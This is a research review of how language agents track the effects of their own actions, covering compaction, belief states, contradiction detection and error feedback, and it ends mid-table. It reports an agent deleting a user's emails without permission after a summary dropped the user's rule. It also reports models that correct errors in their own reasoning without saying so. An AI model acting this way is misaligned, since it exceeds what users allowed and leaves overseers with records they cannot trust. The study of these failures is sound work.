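Tests that put the right action in the prompt can make models look much better at using the state. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, proposes to measure whether an action changes when the state that should decide it changes, and stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. The score is roughly

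B = P(right action | the relevant state changes) − P(action changes | only an irrelevant detail changes).

The model picks from a short list of actions, such as option A, option B, refusing or waiting. The prompt contains fields such as reasons, memories and constraints, and one of them decides the right action. The prompt doesn't reveal which answer the scoring program counts as correct. Jia then removes the decisive field, replaces it with one from a different case, or shows only the decisive field.

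Removing the decisive field lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 99.8% to 3.7%. When Jia showed GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-Max only that field, both were right every time. When the field came from the wrong case, they were right at most 1.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4 mini followed the wrong field in 95.8% of cases.

These results look much better for the models than those from the lock task, where an accurate table helped so little. But when the decisive field was tested alone, it contained a code for the right action. Jia's field can therefore give the model the action directly, whereas the lock table only lists `beta.log` as locked and the model must still apply the rule. GPT-5.4 mini also followed a field from the wrong case, which resembles what happened when Qwen3-8B received reasoning from the wrong history. So the test shows that models follow such a field, but it provides less evidence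 about whether they can turn a fact into an action.

Jia also tested the measure on 300 real software problems, for which six models had to name the file that needed fixing. Adding the binding score to predictors such as the model's confidence and the problem's length raised the AUROC for predicting success from 0.873 to 0.935. Jia got the score by testing the same model on the same problem in other ways, so it may partly measure how easy the problem was. The models only had to find the file, so the result doesn't concern the effects of edits.

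### Larger models

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models to choose the next action in a situation and, separately, to answer factual questions about it, such as whether the last action had succeeded and what the agent was carrying. Most of the 18 systems were fast models that choose from a list of options without writing anything, but GPT-6.1 could reason first. It chose a right action in 88.4% of nearly 20,000 situations. In 85% of the situations where it chose wrong, it answered every factual question correctly.

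That last figure is high largely because GPT-6.1 usually had the facts right, so it isn't strong evidence that the model has the state right but fails to act on it. The model got all the facts right in 94.3% of situations, so most of its mistakes were bound to occur in those situations. It chose wrongly less often when it had all the facts right (10.5% of situations) than when it had at least one wrong (about 30%).

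The questions may also leave out something the decision requires. Li and colleagues therefore give a condition for when a set of questions is sufficient. If S is a group of situations with the same correct answers, and G(s) is the set of right actions in situation s, then some action must be right in all of them:

⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, for s in S.

In situations generated to meet this condition, some models could answer every factual question and could choose perfectly when given only the facts, but scored 20 to 45 percentage points lower when they had to do both from the record. Showing them their own answers recovered 15 to 28 points. A short program that applied the rule to those answers was right 96% to 100% of the time. This is much better evidence that a model can know the facts without using them, because the only missing step was combining facts that the model had.

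In more realistic situations, giving systems the correct facts added at most 7 points for all but two of them. In a simulated household, telling one fast model its next sub-goal added 16 points, while no set of facts added more than 5. These models often lacked a plan. In most of the simulated records, scripted programs had taken the actions, so the models were reading about changes they hadn't made.

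*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) also finds that planning is the main difficulty. Four models managed the stock of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks and had to infer hidden external changes, such as a congested port, from noisy reports. They explained each order in writing, and each model named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week. On a scale where 0 is the cost of a simple rule that ignores the reports and 1 is the cost of a statistical program that uses them well, GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.13 and −0.23, so they did worse than the simple rule even though they had named most of the problems.

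In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had been out of stock for two weeks but ordered nothing, because 104 units were already on their way. Many of those units were held up by port congestion that the model had identified, so it had the relevant fact and failed to apply it. Other losses are harder to interpret, because naming a problem is easier than judging how long it will last, and because the statistical program, unlike the models, knew the true probabilities. Deb and Krishnan also found that the models ran out of stock more often in weeks when they had named a current problem than in weeks when they had missed it. This is probably because serious problems are easier to notice.

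The gap between recognising a change and acting on it also appears when a user mentions the change in passing. The long conversations in *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) contain such changes. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the change in 92% of such cases when asked directly whether the old fact still held. When a request depended on the new fact without mentioning either fact, it took the change into account in 71%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 76% and 39%.

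Both models did far worse when the request assumed that the old fact was still true. Gemini scored 30% and Qwen 4%. Chao and colleagues count going along with such a request as a failure, but users generally know more about their own lives than the model does. If someone who recently broke a leg says they ride every day and asks for a bicycle maintenance plan, the model might reasonably conclude that the leg has healed. A similar assumption about a file that an agent has just moved is less reasonable, since the agent can check the disk.

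## Event boundaries and shortened histories

In most of the experiments so far, the model had the whole record of its work in its context. On a long task, the record eventually becomes too long for the context, and the scaffold replaces most of it with a summary. People also find it harder to remember the recent past, often when one event ends and another begins. Psychologists have a theory of why this happens, though some of the best-known evidence for it is weak.

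### Replacing the model or changing part of it

According to event segmentation theory, which Zacks and colleagues proposed in 2007, people use a model of the current event to predict what comes next. For example, they expect someone to ask for their ticket on a train, but not in a restaurant. When these predictions begin to fail, people perceive an event boundary, clear the old model from working memory and build a new one.

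Psychologists call this global updating. The event-indexing model instead implies incremental updating, in which readers update only the dimension that has changed in the story. Bailey and Zacks, in *Situation Model Updating in Young and Older Adults* (2015), illustrate the difference with a character named Elvira, who has a beehive hairdo and is watching films in a basement. She then goes up to the kitchen for milk. The basement should become harder to recall with either kind of updating, but the hairdo should become harder to recall only with global updating.

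They tested this with the stories that Campos-Rojas and Ibáñez-Orellana later used in an eye-tracking study. In each test, a phrase such as "dimly lit room" appeared early in an event. A few sentences later, the story turned to a different character, moved to a different place, or did neither. Participants then said whether they had read the phrase. The table gives the predictions and the average response times, in standard deviations from each person's average.

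| | No change | Phrase about what stayed the same | Phrase about what changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental updating predicts | Fast | Fast | Slow |
| Global updating predicts | Fast | Slow | Slow |
| Adults aged 61 to 79 | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Adults aged 18 to 23 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.06 |

The older adults' results fit global updating. The young adults' differences were not statistically reliable. Bailey and Zacks call the young adults' results a mix of global and incremental updating, though by the paper's own predictions the pattern looks incremental. Neither group became less accurate after a change, so a boundary at most slowed access to earlier details.

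People may well update their understanding of a situation both one dimension at a time and several at once. Kurby and Zacks (2012) asked readers to think aloud. In the middle of an event, readers tended to mention the dimension that had just changed, and at event boundaries they tended to mention several dimensions.

Brich, Papenmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Construction or updating?*, found a similar division with picture stories. A blank panel sometimes replaced an important picture. If the same event continued afterwards, people looked longer at the next picture, presumably because they had to work out what they had missed. If a new event began, they looked longer still, whether or not there had been a blank. However, the new event came from a different story, which is a much sharper break than an ordinary change of scene.

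### Walking through doorways

In the best-known experiment on event boundaries, by Radvansky and Copeland (2006), people carried objects between tables in a virtual building. On the way, a description such as "red cube" appeared, and they had to say whether it matched the object they were carrying or the one they had just put down. They failed to recognise these objects more often after walking through a doorway than after staying in the same room. Unlike most studies of readers, this experiment tested people's memory of changes they had made themselves.

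McFadyen, Nolan and colleagues (2021), in *Doorways do not always cause forgetting*, mostly failed to reproduce the effect of doorways on memory. In their first experiment, 29 people in virtual reality recognised about 95% of the objects with or without a doorway. That left little room for a difference, so in the second experiment 45 people also had to count backwards. They recognised about 82% either way, but a doorway made them more likely to accept a wrong combination, such as a blue cone after they had handled a blue cube and a red cone (38% with a doorway, 30% without).

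In two further experiments, people memorised the positions of 16 butterfly pictures and then walked along a corridor or watched a video of the walk. Curtains across the corridor changed their scores by only 0.4 percentage points.

These failures don't rule out the original effect. The participants in virtual reality did not steer themselves, and an earlier study found about half the usual effect under such conditions. The rooms also looked identical, and curtains may be poor boundaries. But McFadyen and colleagues point out that in some earlier studies, the difference was only one or two answers per person.

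Radvansky's own group has since had mixed results with a related finding, that people remember a list of words better if they learn half of it in each of two rooms. Crockett, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Walking through doorways helps remembering, but not for long*, report that a doorway in the middle of the list made people worse at recalling the two words next to it in one experiment and better in another. The improvement appeared only when people were tested immediately in the next room.

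Crockett and colleagues also mention a study in which people read a story in either one or two rooms. Those who read it in two rooms remembered the wording and the individual claims less well but understood the situation better. This suggests that boundaries may affect these three levels of memory for a text differently. Because the effects are so inconsistent, they are a poor standard for judging an agent.

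### Do language models divide stories into events?

Language models can mark event boundaries when asked. In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3 to copy three stories and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. They compared these line breaks with the points where many listeners had pressed a button to mark a new event. GPT-3 found too many events. In a science fiction story, for example, it found 139, while the listeners' consensus was 30. Asking for "long" events reduced GPT-3's count to 76.

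Michelmann and colleagues report that GPT-3 was closer to the consensus than the average listener was. In the shortest story, it disagreed with the consensus at about 26% of the sentence breaks, compared with 28% for individuals hearing the story for the first time. But anyone who marks few boundaries will tend to score well on this measure. The published figures imply 94 sentence breaks, 19 of which the consensus marked, so marking none at all would have given a disagreement of only 20%. GPT-3's boundaries also matched the consensus better than randomly shuffled ones did, which is stronger evidence of agreement. However, unlike first-time listeners, GPT-3 could read ahead before placing a boundary.

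A model's predictions also carry information about event boundaries, even when the model isn't asked to identify them. Kumar and colleagues (2022), cited by Michelmann and colleagues, found that Bayesian surprise helps predict where people perceive boundaries. Bayesian surprise measures how much new information changes a model's predictions, so the finding fits the idea that people perceive boundaries when their predictions fail. But a model's predictions could change sharply at a new scene even if its representation of the previous scene stayed the same.

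Marking a boundary is therefore different from updating at one. To test for updating, researchers could adapt Bailey and Zacks's experiment by giving a model two texts of equal length, one with a boundary and one without, and asking about an earlier detail in each. A human-like model would retrieve the detail less reliably when a boundary came after it, though there is less reason to expect this effect in a model that still has the earlier text in its context.

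### When the agent's history disappears

Compaction removes earlier text from the model's input. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes it as a process in which the agent summarises its history or selects parts of it, and from then on sends only the result to the model. A handoff, in which one agent passes unfinished work and some notes to another, has a similar effect.

Long tasks need compaction repeatedly. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes how each new summary draws on the previous one and on what has happened since:

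M(t) = C(M(t−1), H(t)),

where M(t) is the summary after the t-th compaction, H(t) is the new stretch of history and C is the method of summarising. The formula has the same form as the one for a reader updating a situation model. If M(t−1) omits a detail and H(t) doesn't repeat it, M(t) can't contain it.

The comparison between compaction and a human event boundary is only an analogy. People perceive a new event when something meaningful changes, but scaffolds usually compact when the context is 90% to 95% full, which could be halfway through a group of edits. The people in Bailey and Zacks's experiment could still retrieve earlier details from long-term memory, while a model can't retrieve deleted text unless the scaffold has saved it. However, an agent can reread its files, and people can't replay most of what has happened to them.

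Any summary shorter than the history has to lose something. *KVMem* (2026) puts this formally. For some pair of different histories, H₁ and H₂,

C(H₁) = C(H₂).

Suppose an agent moved `report.txt` to `archive` in one history and to `drafts` in another, and both summaries record only that it tidied the directory. The agent can't tell from the summary where the file is, but it can find out by listing the folders. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries tend to lose exact values and exceptions to general rules first. They may also drop failed attempts, which makes a run look cleaner than it was. Losing a record can help, though, if the record is out of date.

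### What summaries leave out

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested compaction on long research and programming tasks. They set the scaffold to compact at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two or fewer at the highest. Yet the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have million-token context windows, barely changed.

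The older GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive. When reproducing the results of research papers, it scored 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at settings of 260,000 tokens or more. Saving the full history to a file for the agent to consult didn't reliably help any model. These comparisons used only a few tasks with two runs each, so they could have missed moderate effects.

Salle and colleagues explain that scores stayed stable because the agents' code and results were on disk, so the agents could recover most of what the summary left out. But the user's rules existed only in the context. In one benchmark, agents had to recreate a program and were not allowed to copy the original, use the internet or build on the original's code. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

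About a third of the rules survived ten compactions. If every compaction lost a third of the remaining rules, only about 2% would have survived ((2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.02), so a rule that is included in the first summary seems to have a good chance of staying. The runs with ten compactions may also differ from the others, because some models compact much more often.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, show that an agent can break a rule after compaction removes it from the context. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user said something like "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

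The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the rule survived (8%). But when the rule was repeated after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the missing rule can't fully explain the deletions. In one example, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

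In a larger test with several summarising methods, only 17% of inserted rules survived on average. The rate is probably higher in ordinary use. To reach 100,000 tokens of chat, for example, Wang and colleagues joined about 128 separate conversations, and a summary might reasonably drop an instruction from the first. But rules that occurred naturally in coding tasks survived only somewhat more often, at most 28.6% of the time. A separate program that collected the user's rules and attached them to the summary preserved over 90% of the inserted ones.

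Both studies counted lost rules, but neither measured whether agents lost track of their own changes. Many of those changes leave traces that the agent can check, such as an edited file, but others may not. If an agent emails a customer and the summary omits this, the agent may send the message again unless it can look in the sent folder.

### Keeping a belief state instead

Rather than wait until the context is full, an agent can maintain a short account of the situation and update it at every step. In decision theory, the ideal version is a belief state, the probability of every possible world state given everything the agent has done and seen:

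b(t) = P(s(t) | the record up to step t).

An exact belief state gives the probability of every possible state of the world, based on the agent's past actions and observations. An agent that had one could discard its record of those actions and observations without losing anything relevant to its decisions. Nobody can write out these probabilities for a whole computer or even a house, so practical systems approximate them.

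*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has a model note how far the task has progressed and decide which tool replies to keep. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write short claims about the world, each with a label from "confirmed" to "unknown", and a second model to act on those claims. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores the agent's beliefs as lists of numbers instead of text. The table compares each system with an agent that reads its full history. ALFWorld is a simulated household, and the other tests in the table are text adventures.

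| System | What it stores | What it uses for an update | Success, compared with full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| PABU | Progress, actions tried at this stage, available actions, selected replies | Old belief, last action, reply | 90.0% v. 84.5% (ALFWorld) |
| Agent-BRACE | Claims with certainty labels | Goal, old belief, reply | 72.8% v. 58.3% (3 billion parameters); 79.3% v. 74.0% (4 billion) |
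| LAMB | Numbers for shared facts and eight competing guesses | Old belief, last action, reply | 92.5% v. 62.5% (ALFWorld) |

PABU is best known for completing 81.0% of tasks across eight environments, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier system, a larger gain than the one in the table. But much of that gain probably came from better training examples. On ALFWorld, these examples alone raised the completion rate of an agent with its full history from 48.5% to 84.5%. The belief state added another 5.5 points and halved the text the model had to read.

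Agent-BRACE did much better than a version that kept an ordinary summary, but Singh and colleagues had not trained the summarising model. That version scored 39.4% with the smaller model and 45.3% with the larger. An untrained model that wrote labelled claims instead scored 51.3% and 56.7%, so the format itself seems to add about 12 points. On cooking tasks, however, the larger model succeeded less often with the belief state (69.0%) than with the full history (75.5%).

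The certainty labels are also less accurate than Singh and colleagues suggest. They report that the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, fell from 0.40 to 0.28 during an episode. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is better. Part of the problem may be the scoring, which treats "unknown" as a probability of zero.

Agent-BRACE's belief model doesn't receive the last action as input, which is a more serious limitation for agents that change things. The omission matters little in a text adventure, where the reply usually describes what the player has just done. But if an agent runs `mv report.txt archive` and gets the reply "ok", the model's input is only the old belief and "ok", which don't show that anything has moved. PABU and LAMB include the action in the update.

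LAMB also compares what each of its guesses predicted with what actually happened. If ℓ(i) is the logarithm of the probability that guess i gave to the outcome of the action, its evidence score is

ε(i) = ℓ(i) − the average of ℓ over all guesses.

If there are only two guesses, and one gave the outcome a probability of 0.8 while the other gave it 0.2, their scores are about +0.69 and −0.69. LAMB uses these scores to revise the guesses and then calculates a weight for each. As in event segmentation theory, failed predictions drive the update, but LAMB updates at every step and has no event boundaries.

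Learning from outcomes seems to keep agents from repeating actions that recently failed. On ALFWorld, about 20% of PABU's actions were such repeats, and none of LAMB's were. Ding and colleagues suggest that text memories often record that an agent tried something but not whether or why it failed. But LAMB had the advantage of being trained with the simulator's true state, which developers rarely have for real projects.

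Gemini 3 Flash, with its full history and no special training, beat LAMB on ALFWorld (97.5% vs. 92.5%) but did worse on simulated science tasks (72.5% vs. 83.5%). LAMB needed only about 14 steps per ALFWorld task, so a capable model can easily keep the whole history in its context. The results don't show whether a belief state would work better than compaction for a coding agent several hundred thousand tokens into a task.

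## Noticing that something does not fit

An agent that has lost track of a change can still recover if it notices that something is wrong. Suppose it deletes `report.txt`, and twenty turns later a command prints the file's contents. The output looks normal unless the agent connects it with the deletion. Psychologists have long used contradictions in stories to test whether readers make this kind of connection.

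### The contradiction paradigm

In the contradiction paradigm, researchers write two versions of a story that differ only in an early passage. In the best-known example, by Albrecht and O'Brien (1993), that passage describes Mary as either a vegetarian or a fan of junk food, and she later orders a cheeseburger. Readers take longer over the sentence about her order if she is a vegetarian. The sentence is the same in both versions, so its length and wording can't explain the difference.

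The order also fits the sentences just before it, so the slowdown suggests that readers regain access to information from much earlier in the story. It doesn't show that they check each sentence against everything they know about Mary. *Knowledge revision processes during reading* describes a version of the memory-based view in which the new sentence brings back the old fact, and the reader then combines the two and checks whether the result is consistent. On this account, people can miss a contradiction because the new sentence doesn't activate the old fact strongly enough.

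Researchers have disagreed about how quickly readers notice a contradiction. Albrecht and O'Brien timed whole sentences, so their readers might have noticed it only when they paused at the end. Guzman and Klin (2000) split the sentence over two lines and found a reliable delay only on the second line, which came after the contradictory words.

Stewart, Kidd and Haigh (2009), in *Early Sensitivity to Discourse-Level Anomalies*, had people read one word at a time. In one story, a singer stands either at the side or at the centre of the stage. Four sentences later, she moves to the centre, which is impossible if she is already there. Readers slowed down at the contradictory words, which came in the middle of the sentence. A second experiment with contradictions about characters gave the same result. So people can notice a conflict almost immediately, even when the relevant fact is several sentences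 back.

### Do language models notice the cheeseburger?

In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026) gave such stories to six language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used 18 pairs of stories from a study of human readers and wrote seven more with Claude's help. As in the human experiments, the contradictions are in the text, and the models did nothing to cause them.

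The researchers first measured how unexpected each model found the critical sentence. If the sentence has n tokens, w(1) to w(n), and comes after the story so far, S, its perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log P(w(i) | S, w(1), ..., w(i−1))).

All six models had higher average perplexity when the sentence contradicted the story, which means that they gave the words a lower probability on average. This is probably the closest equivalent of the reading-time result, since measuring perplexity doesn't require asking the model a question about the story.

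They then trained linear probes to tell the two versions apart, using the activations at the end of either the critical sentence or the story. They also asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt. The differences in the last column of the table are calculated from the paper's average ratings, because the differences printed in the paper don't match those averages.

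| Model | Probe at the critical sentence | Probe at the end | Rating, consistent | Rating, contradictory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 | 1.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 | 0.68 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 | 0.20 |
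| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 | 1.17 |

The probes did well at the critical sentence and much worse at the end, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the ratings barely separated the two versions. Asking a true-or-false question about whether the story was coherent did not help. The last two models in the table reason in writing before they answer, and they sometimes found problems that weren't there. Qwen3, for example, called it odd that a character exercised before and after his walks.

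The comparison favours the probes because the researchers trained them on labelled examples and applied them in the right place, whereas a model rating a story has to find the problem itself and decide how much it matters. An otherwise sensible story with one strange order might deserve a 6.

### Why the signal fades

De Langis and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker probes at the end of the story. The model may lose the distinction as it processes the rest of it. Or the information may stay in the activations at the critical sentence, where attention can still reach it, without being copied forward to the last word.

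The second explanation fits other experiments, which suggest that models assemble information late. Nothing at the end of the story depends on whether Mary's order made sense, so keeping that information would help a model little. But the question about coherence should then prompt the model to retrieve it, and most of the ratings suggest that this rarely happened.

In favour of the first explanation, de Langis and colleagues point out that Llama 3.1 70B had both the best probe result at the end and the best ratings. Qwen2.5 72B matched Llama's probe result but had a much smaller difference in ratings. Neither explanation has strong support, and both could be partly right.

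It is also unclear what the probes detected. A vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger is surprising as well as contradictory, and many good stories contain surprises. The researchers therefore tested a third version, in which Mary's friend Joan overhears a conversation about a vegetarian and wrongly assumes it is about Mary. Mary's order now makes sense, even though the story has just mentioned a vegetarian.

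Probes separated the third version from the contradictory one with only 41% to 64% accuracy, compared with 80% to 92% for the original pairs. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may register surprise more than incoherence. But if so, the probes should also have separated the third version from the ordinary consistent one, and their accuracy there was only 43% to 54%. The probes may just have had too few stories to learn from. People are not perfect at this either, since in some experiments readers slowed down a little even when the story said that Mary was no longer a vegetarian.

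### Broken settings and broken traits

In ten of the 25 pairs, the critical event conflicts with the setting, such as a rainstorm during a holiday in the desert. In the other fifteen, it conflicts with a character's traits. Perplexity rose more for setting conflicts, and the probes generally detected them better.

De Langis and colleagues suggest that models rely on general knowledge to notice when a setting does not fit. Rain in a desert is unusual in any story, but a cheeseburger is odd only because Mary is a vegetarian in this one. In the terms used for agents, models notice a violation of the rule T more easily than a conflict with the current state s(t).

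The researchers found no such difference in people, who took 1,968 milliseconds on average to read the critical sentences about settings and 1,914 for those about traits. But these averages combine the consistent and contradictory versions, so they don't show how much each kind of contradiction slowed people down. The researchers had too little data to test this.

If the difference is real, agents may have trouble with the contradictions that matter for tracking their own changes. For example, an agent would probably notice a negative file size in a directory listing, which is wrong on any computer, but it might not notice that the listing still includes a file it deleted an hour ago, because such a listing looks normal.

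### Expecting a result

To notice that an action has gone wrong, an agent often needs some idea of what should have happened. For example, if an agent adds three tests to a suite of 212 passing tests and the next run reports 212 passing, it can only spot the problem if it expected 215. It doesn't need an expectation when a command returns an explicit error.

Researchers measure how well models anticipate replies with next-observation prediction. A model receives the record and the next action, and writes the reply that it expects:

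ô(t+1) = f(record up to t, a(t)).

Here ô(t+1) is the predicted reply and o(t+1) is the actual one. To predict well, the agent must know both the rule T and the current state s(t). An agent that has forgotten that it moved `report.txt` will expect the old path to work, so it can learn from the resulting error that its idea of the state was wrong.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* includes a benchmark with 2,170 such predictions from seven kinds of environment. The records come from real runs by strong agents. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real reply and rates its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness, which gives a score from 0 to 100. Output that follows from the record, such as the text of a file the agent has already seen, must match exactly. Details that nobody could know in advance, such as a process number, only need to be plausible.

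The Qwen Team's largest model trained to simulate environments had the best score, 58.7. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 without such training. The best score on web searches was only 37.8, because predicting search results requires knowing what is on the web.

Long and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the same environments, both with a plain prompt and with their system, which keeps a separate record of the current state.

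| Environment | Best model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* | GPT-5.6 Sol, plain prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol, separate state record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 59.2 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Software engineering | 68.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 |
| Android | 61.7 | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| Web browsing | 54.7 | 54.2 | 59.6 |

On three simulated business services with simpler replies, the plain prompt scored 77 to 89. Models can therefore predict the results of many actions, but their predictions of complex output still contain many errors. These scores may understate how well a model could notice a failure. To notice that a file wasn't created, an agent only has to expect the file in the next listing, not predict the rest of the listing.

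### Predicting success too readily

The errors may matter more if they all go in one direction. Long and colleagues also had one language model stand in for ALFWorld, the simulated household, while another acted as the agent. The agent completed 97% of its tasks when the simulating model had a plain prompt. When the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game, only 3% succeeded.

In one run, the agent tried to put down a box of tissues with a command that the game doesn't support. The simulating model wrongly predicted that the command had worked, and the rest of the run continued as if the agent had put the box down. With Long and colleagues' full system, the simulation correctly left the box in the agent's hands, and the agent then found the right command. Across all the tasks, 85% of the agent's runs with the full system also succeeded on replay.

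The 3% figure exaggerates the problem, because one wrong prediction can ruin a whole replay. The same agent solved 93% of the tasks when it played the real game. It evidently coped well with unsupported commands when the game replied that nothing had happened.

An agent's tendency to expect success is more dangerous when the tool's output contains little information. If the tool prints "ok" whether or not the action worked, an agent that expects success will see nothing in the output that contradicts its expectation.

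### Checking without being asked

In all these tests, the model is asked for a prediction. An agent at work would have to form an expectation without being asked, compare it with the reply, and act on any difference. It could fail at any of these steps even if it can predict replies very well when asked.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* provides some evidence of how accurately agents predict what will happen next when they aren't asked to. In an agent's written reasoning on terminal tasks, 69.9% of such predictions were right. After training on next-observation prediction, this rose to 78.3%, and the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 33.3% to 39.6%.

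In one task, the agent had to configure a mail server that rejected a mailing list's address as unknown. Before the training, it predicted that changing how the server routed messages would be enough, and it tried several such changes until it ran out of time. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the address before looking at the routing, so it added the address to the list of known recipients, and the tests passed.

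The predictions influenced what the agent did. But the percentages only cover turns where the agent wrote down a prediction, and they don't measure whether it noticed when a prediction was wrong. Before the training, the agent in the mail example had plenty of evidence against its prediction but kept trying similar fixes.

A developer could also look for surprising replies without relying on the agent's reasoning. A language model can assign a probability to every token of a tool's reply, just as it did for the cheeseburger. The scaffold could use these probabilities to calculate the reply's perplexity, and ask the agent to look again when the perplexity is unusually high. But surprising replies are often correct, so timestamps and newly opened files would cause many false alarms. The check might also miss a failed deletion, because the model has already seen the unchanged file listing.

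### The same mistake under another label

An agent may fail to notice its own mistake. If it writes "the report is in `drafts`" when the report is in `archive`, later steps can rely on this false claim. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are less likely to point out an error when it appears as part of their own reasoning.

Researchers inserted a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's reasoning about a problem and kept only the problems where the model continued without correcting it. They then told the model to check its reasoning and name any mistake. In some conditions, they also added an exact copy of the claim outside the reasoning, for example as a user message, a calculator's reply, or a note in the system's memory.

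The table gives the share of 30 problems in which the model explicitly rejected the claim.

| Model and task | Claim only in its reasoning | Copy in a user message | Copy in a memory note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 93% |
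| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 93% |

Chen and colleagues tested nine models in 12 model-task pairs. In ten of these pairs, at least one outside label produced a statistically reliable increase, and the largest increase for each pair ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

A copy also draws attention to the claim, whatever its label. To check for this, the researchers repeated the claim inside Qwen2.5 72B's own reasoning, which raised the rate by only 7 points. Wrapping the copy in a meaningless tag raised the rate from 17% to 40%, and putting it in a memory note raised it to 70%. Nearly half of the increase to 70% therefore came from setting the claim apart, and the rest from presenting it as a memory.

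Telling the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3%, and asking it to restate and verify its intermediate results raised it only to 23%.

### Silent corrections

A model that doesn't mention an error may still have corrected it. In many cases, the models worked out the right answer again without commenting on the false claim, and the labels had no reliable effect on how often the final answer was right. Chen and colleagues therefore mainly show that models are less likely to report an error in their own reasoning, not that they fail to detect it.

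Another of their experiments suggests that the false claims can seriously mislead a model that hasn't been asked to check them. On arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5 72B could solve, it adopted a false claim from its own reasoning in 83% of cases, but adopted the same claim from a user, tool or memory at most 3% of the time. Some of this gap arises because a model that continues a line of reasoning will naturally build on the previous step, while a separate message is easier to ignore, so the gap doesn't reflect trust alone. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat its memory as true raised the adoption rate for memory notes from 3% to 70%.

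The results may also not hold for newer models. The researchers selected problems where a model had already failed to correct the false claim, and models that still caught most errors when told to check had little room to improve. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, rejected the false claim every time, whatever its label. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, as if the model had made them. A model's own mistakes might be harder for it to spot, because whatever caused them could also affect the check.

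Silent correction is a bigger problem in an agent's work than in arithmetic. If an agent realises that a file is in `archive` and uses the right path without correcting its earlier note, the wrong location stays in its record. A later summary could repeat the error, and the agent may already have passed it on to the user.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

An error message is one of the clearest signs of a problem that an agent can get. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether such a message makes six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) less likely to repeat the call that caused it.

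Each test starts with a partly completed office task, such as sending a message to a contact. The record then shows a faulty call, perhaps with a required argument missing, and the resulting error. If C is the record before the call, a the call and o the error message, the benefit of the feedback is

G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, o).

G is positive if the failure makes the model less likely to write the same call again. It was negative on average for every model, meaning the failed call became more likely. Among four possible calls, including the correct one, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. If the models had always chosen the most probable next token, they would have written the exact failed call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. Nearly all of these exact repeats came from the three models in the SmolLM2 family.

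To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply, n ("Call recorded."). The increase then splits into two parts:

−G = [log P(a | C, a, n) − log P(a | C)] + [log P(a | C, a, o) − log P(a | C, a, n)].

Having the call in the record at all accounted for 83% of the increase, as distinct from learning that it failed. Models tend to copy text from their context, and the error message was not enough to stop these models from doing so. Making the message more detailed or instructing the models not to repeat failed calls changed almost nothing. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed about three quarters of the effect.

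### Mistakes the agent really made

The faulty calls in these tests were again planted, and the models were unlikely to write them on their own, so copying could raise their probability a lot. When an agent makes its own mistake, the faulty call is already the one it is most likely to write, so copying can raise its probability less.

Gumaan also let a model with half a billion parameters work freely on 24 tasks, taking up to six steps on each. The table shows how often its failed calls repeated an earlier failed call.

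| What happens after a failed call | Failed calls that are repeats | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The call and the error stay in the record | 31% | 42% |
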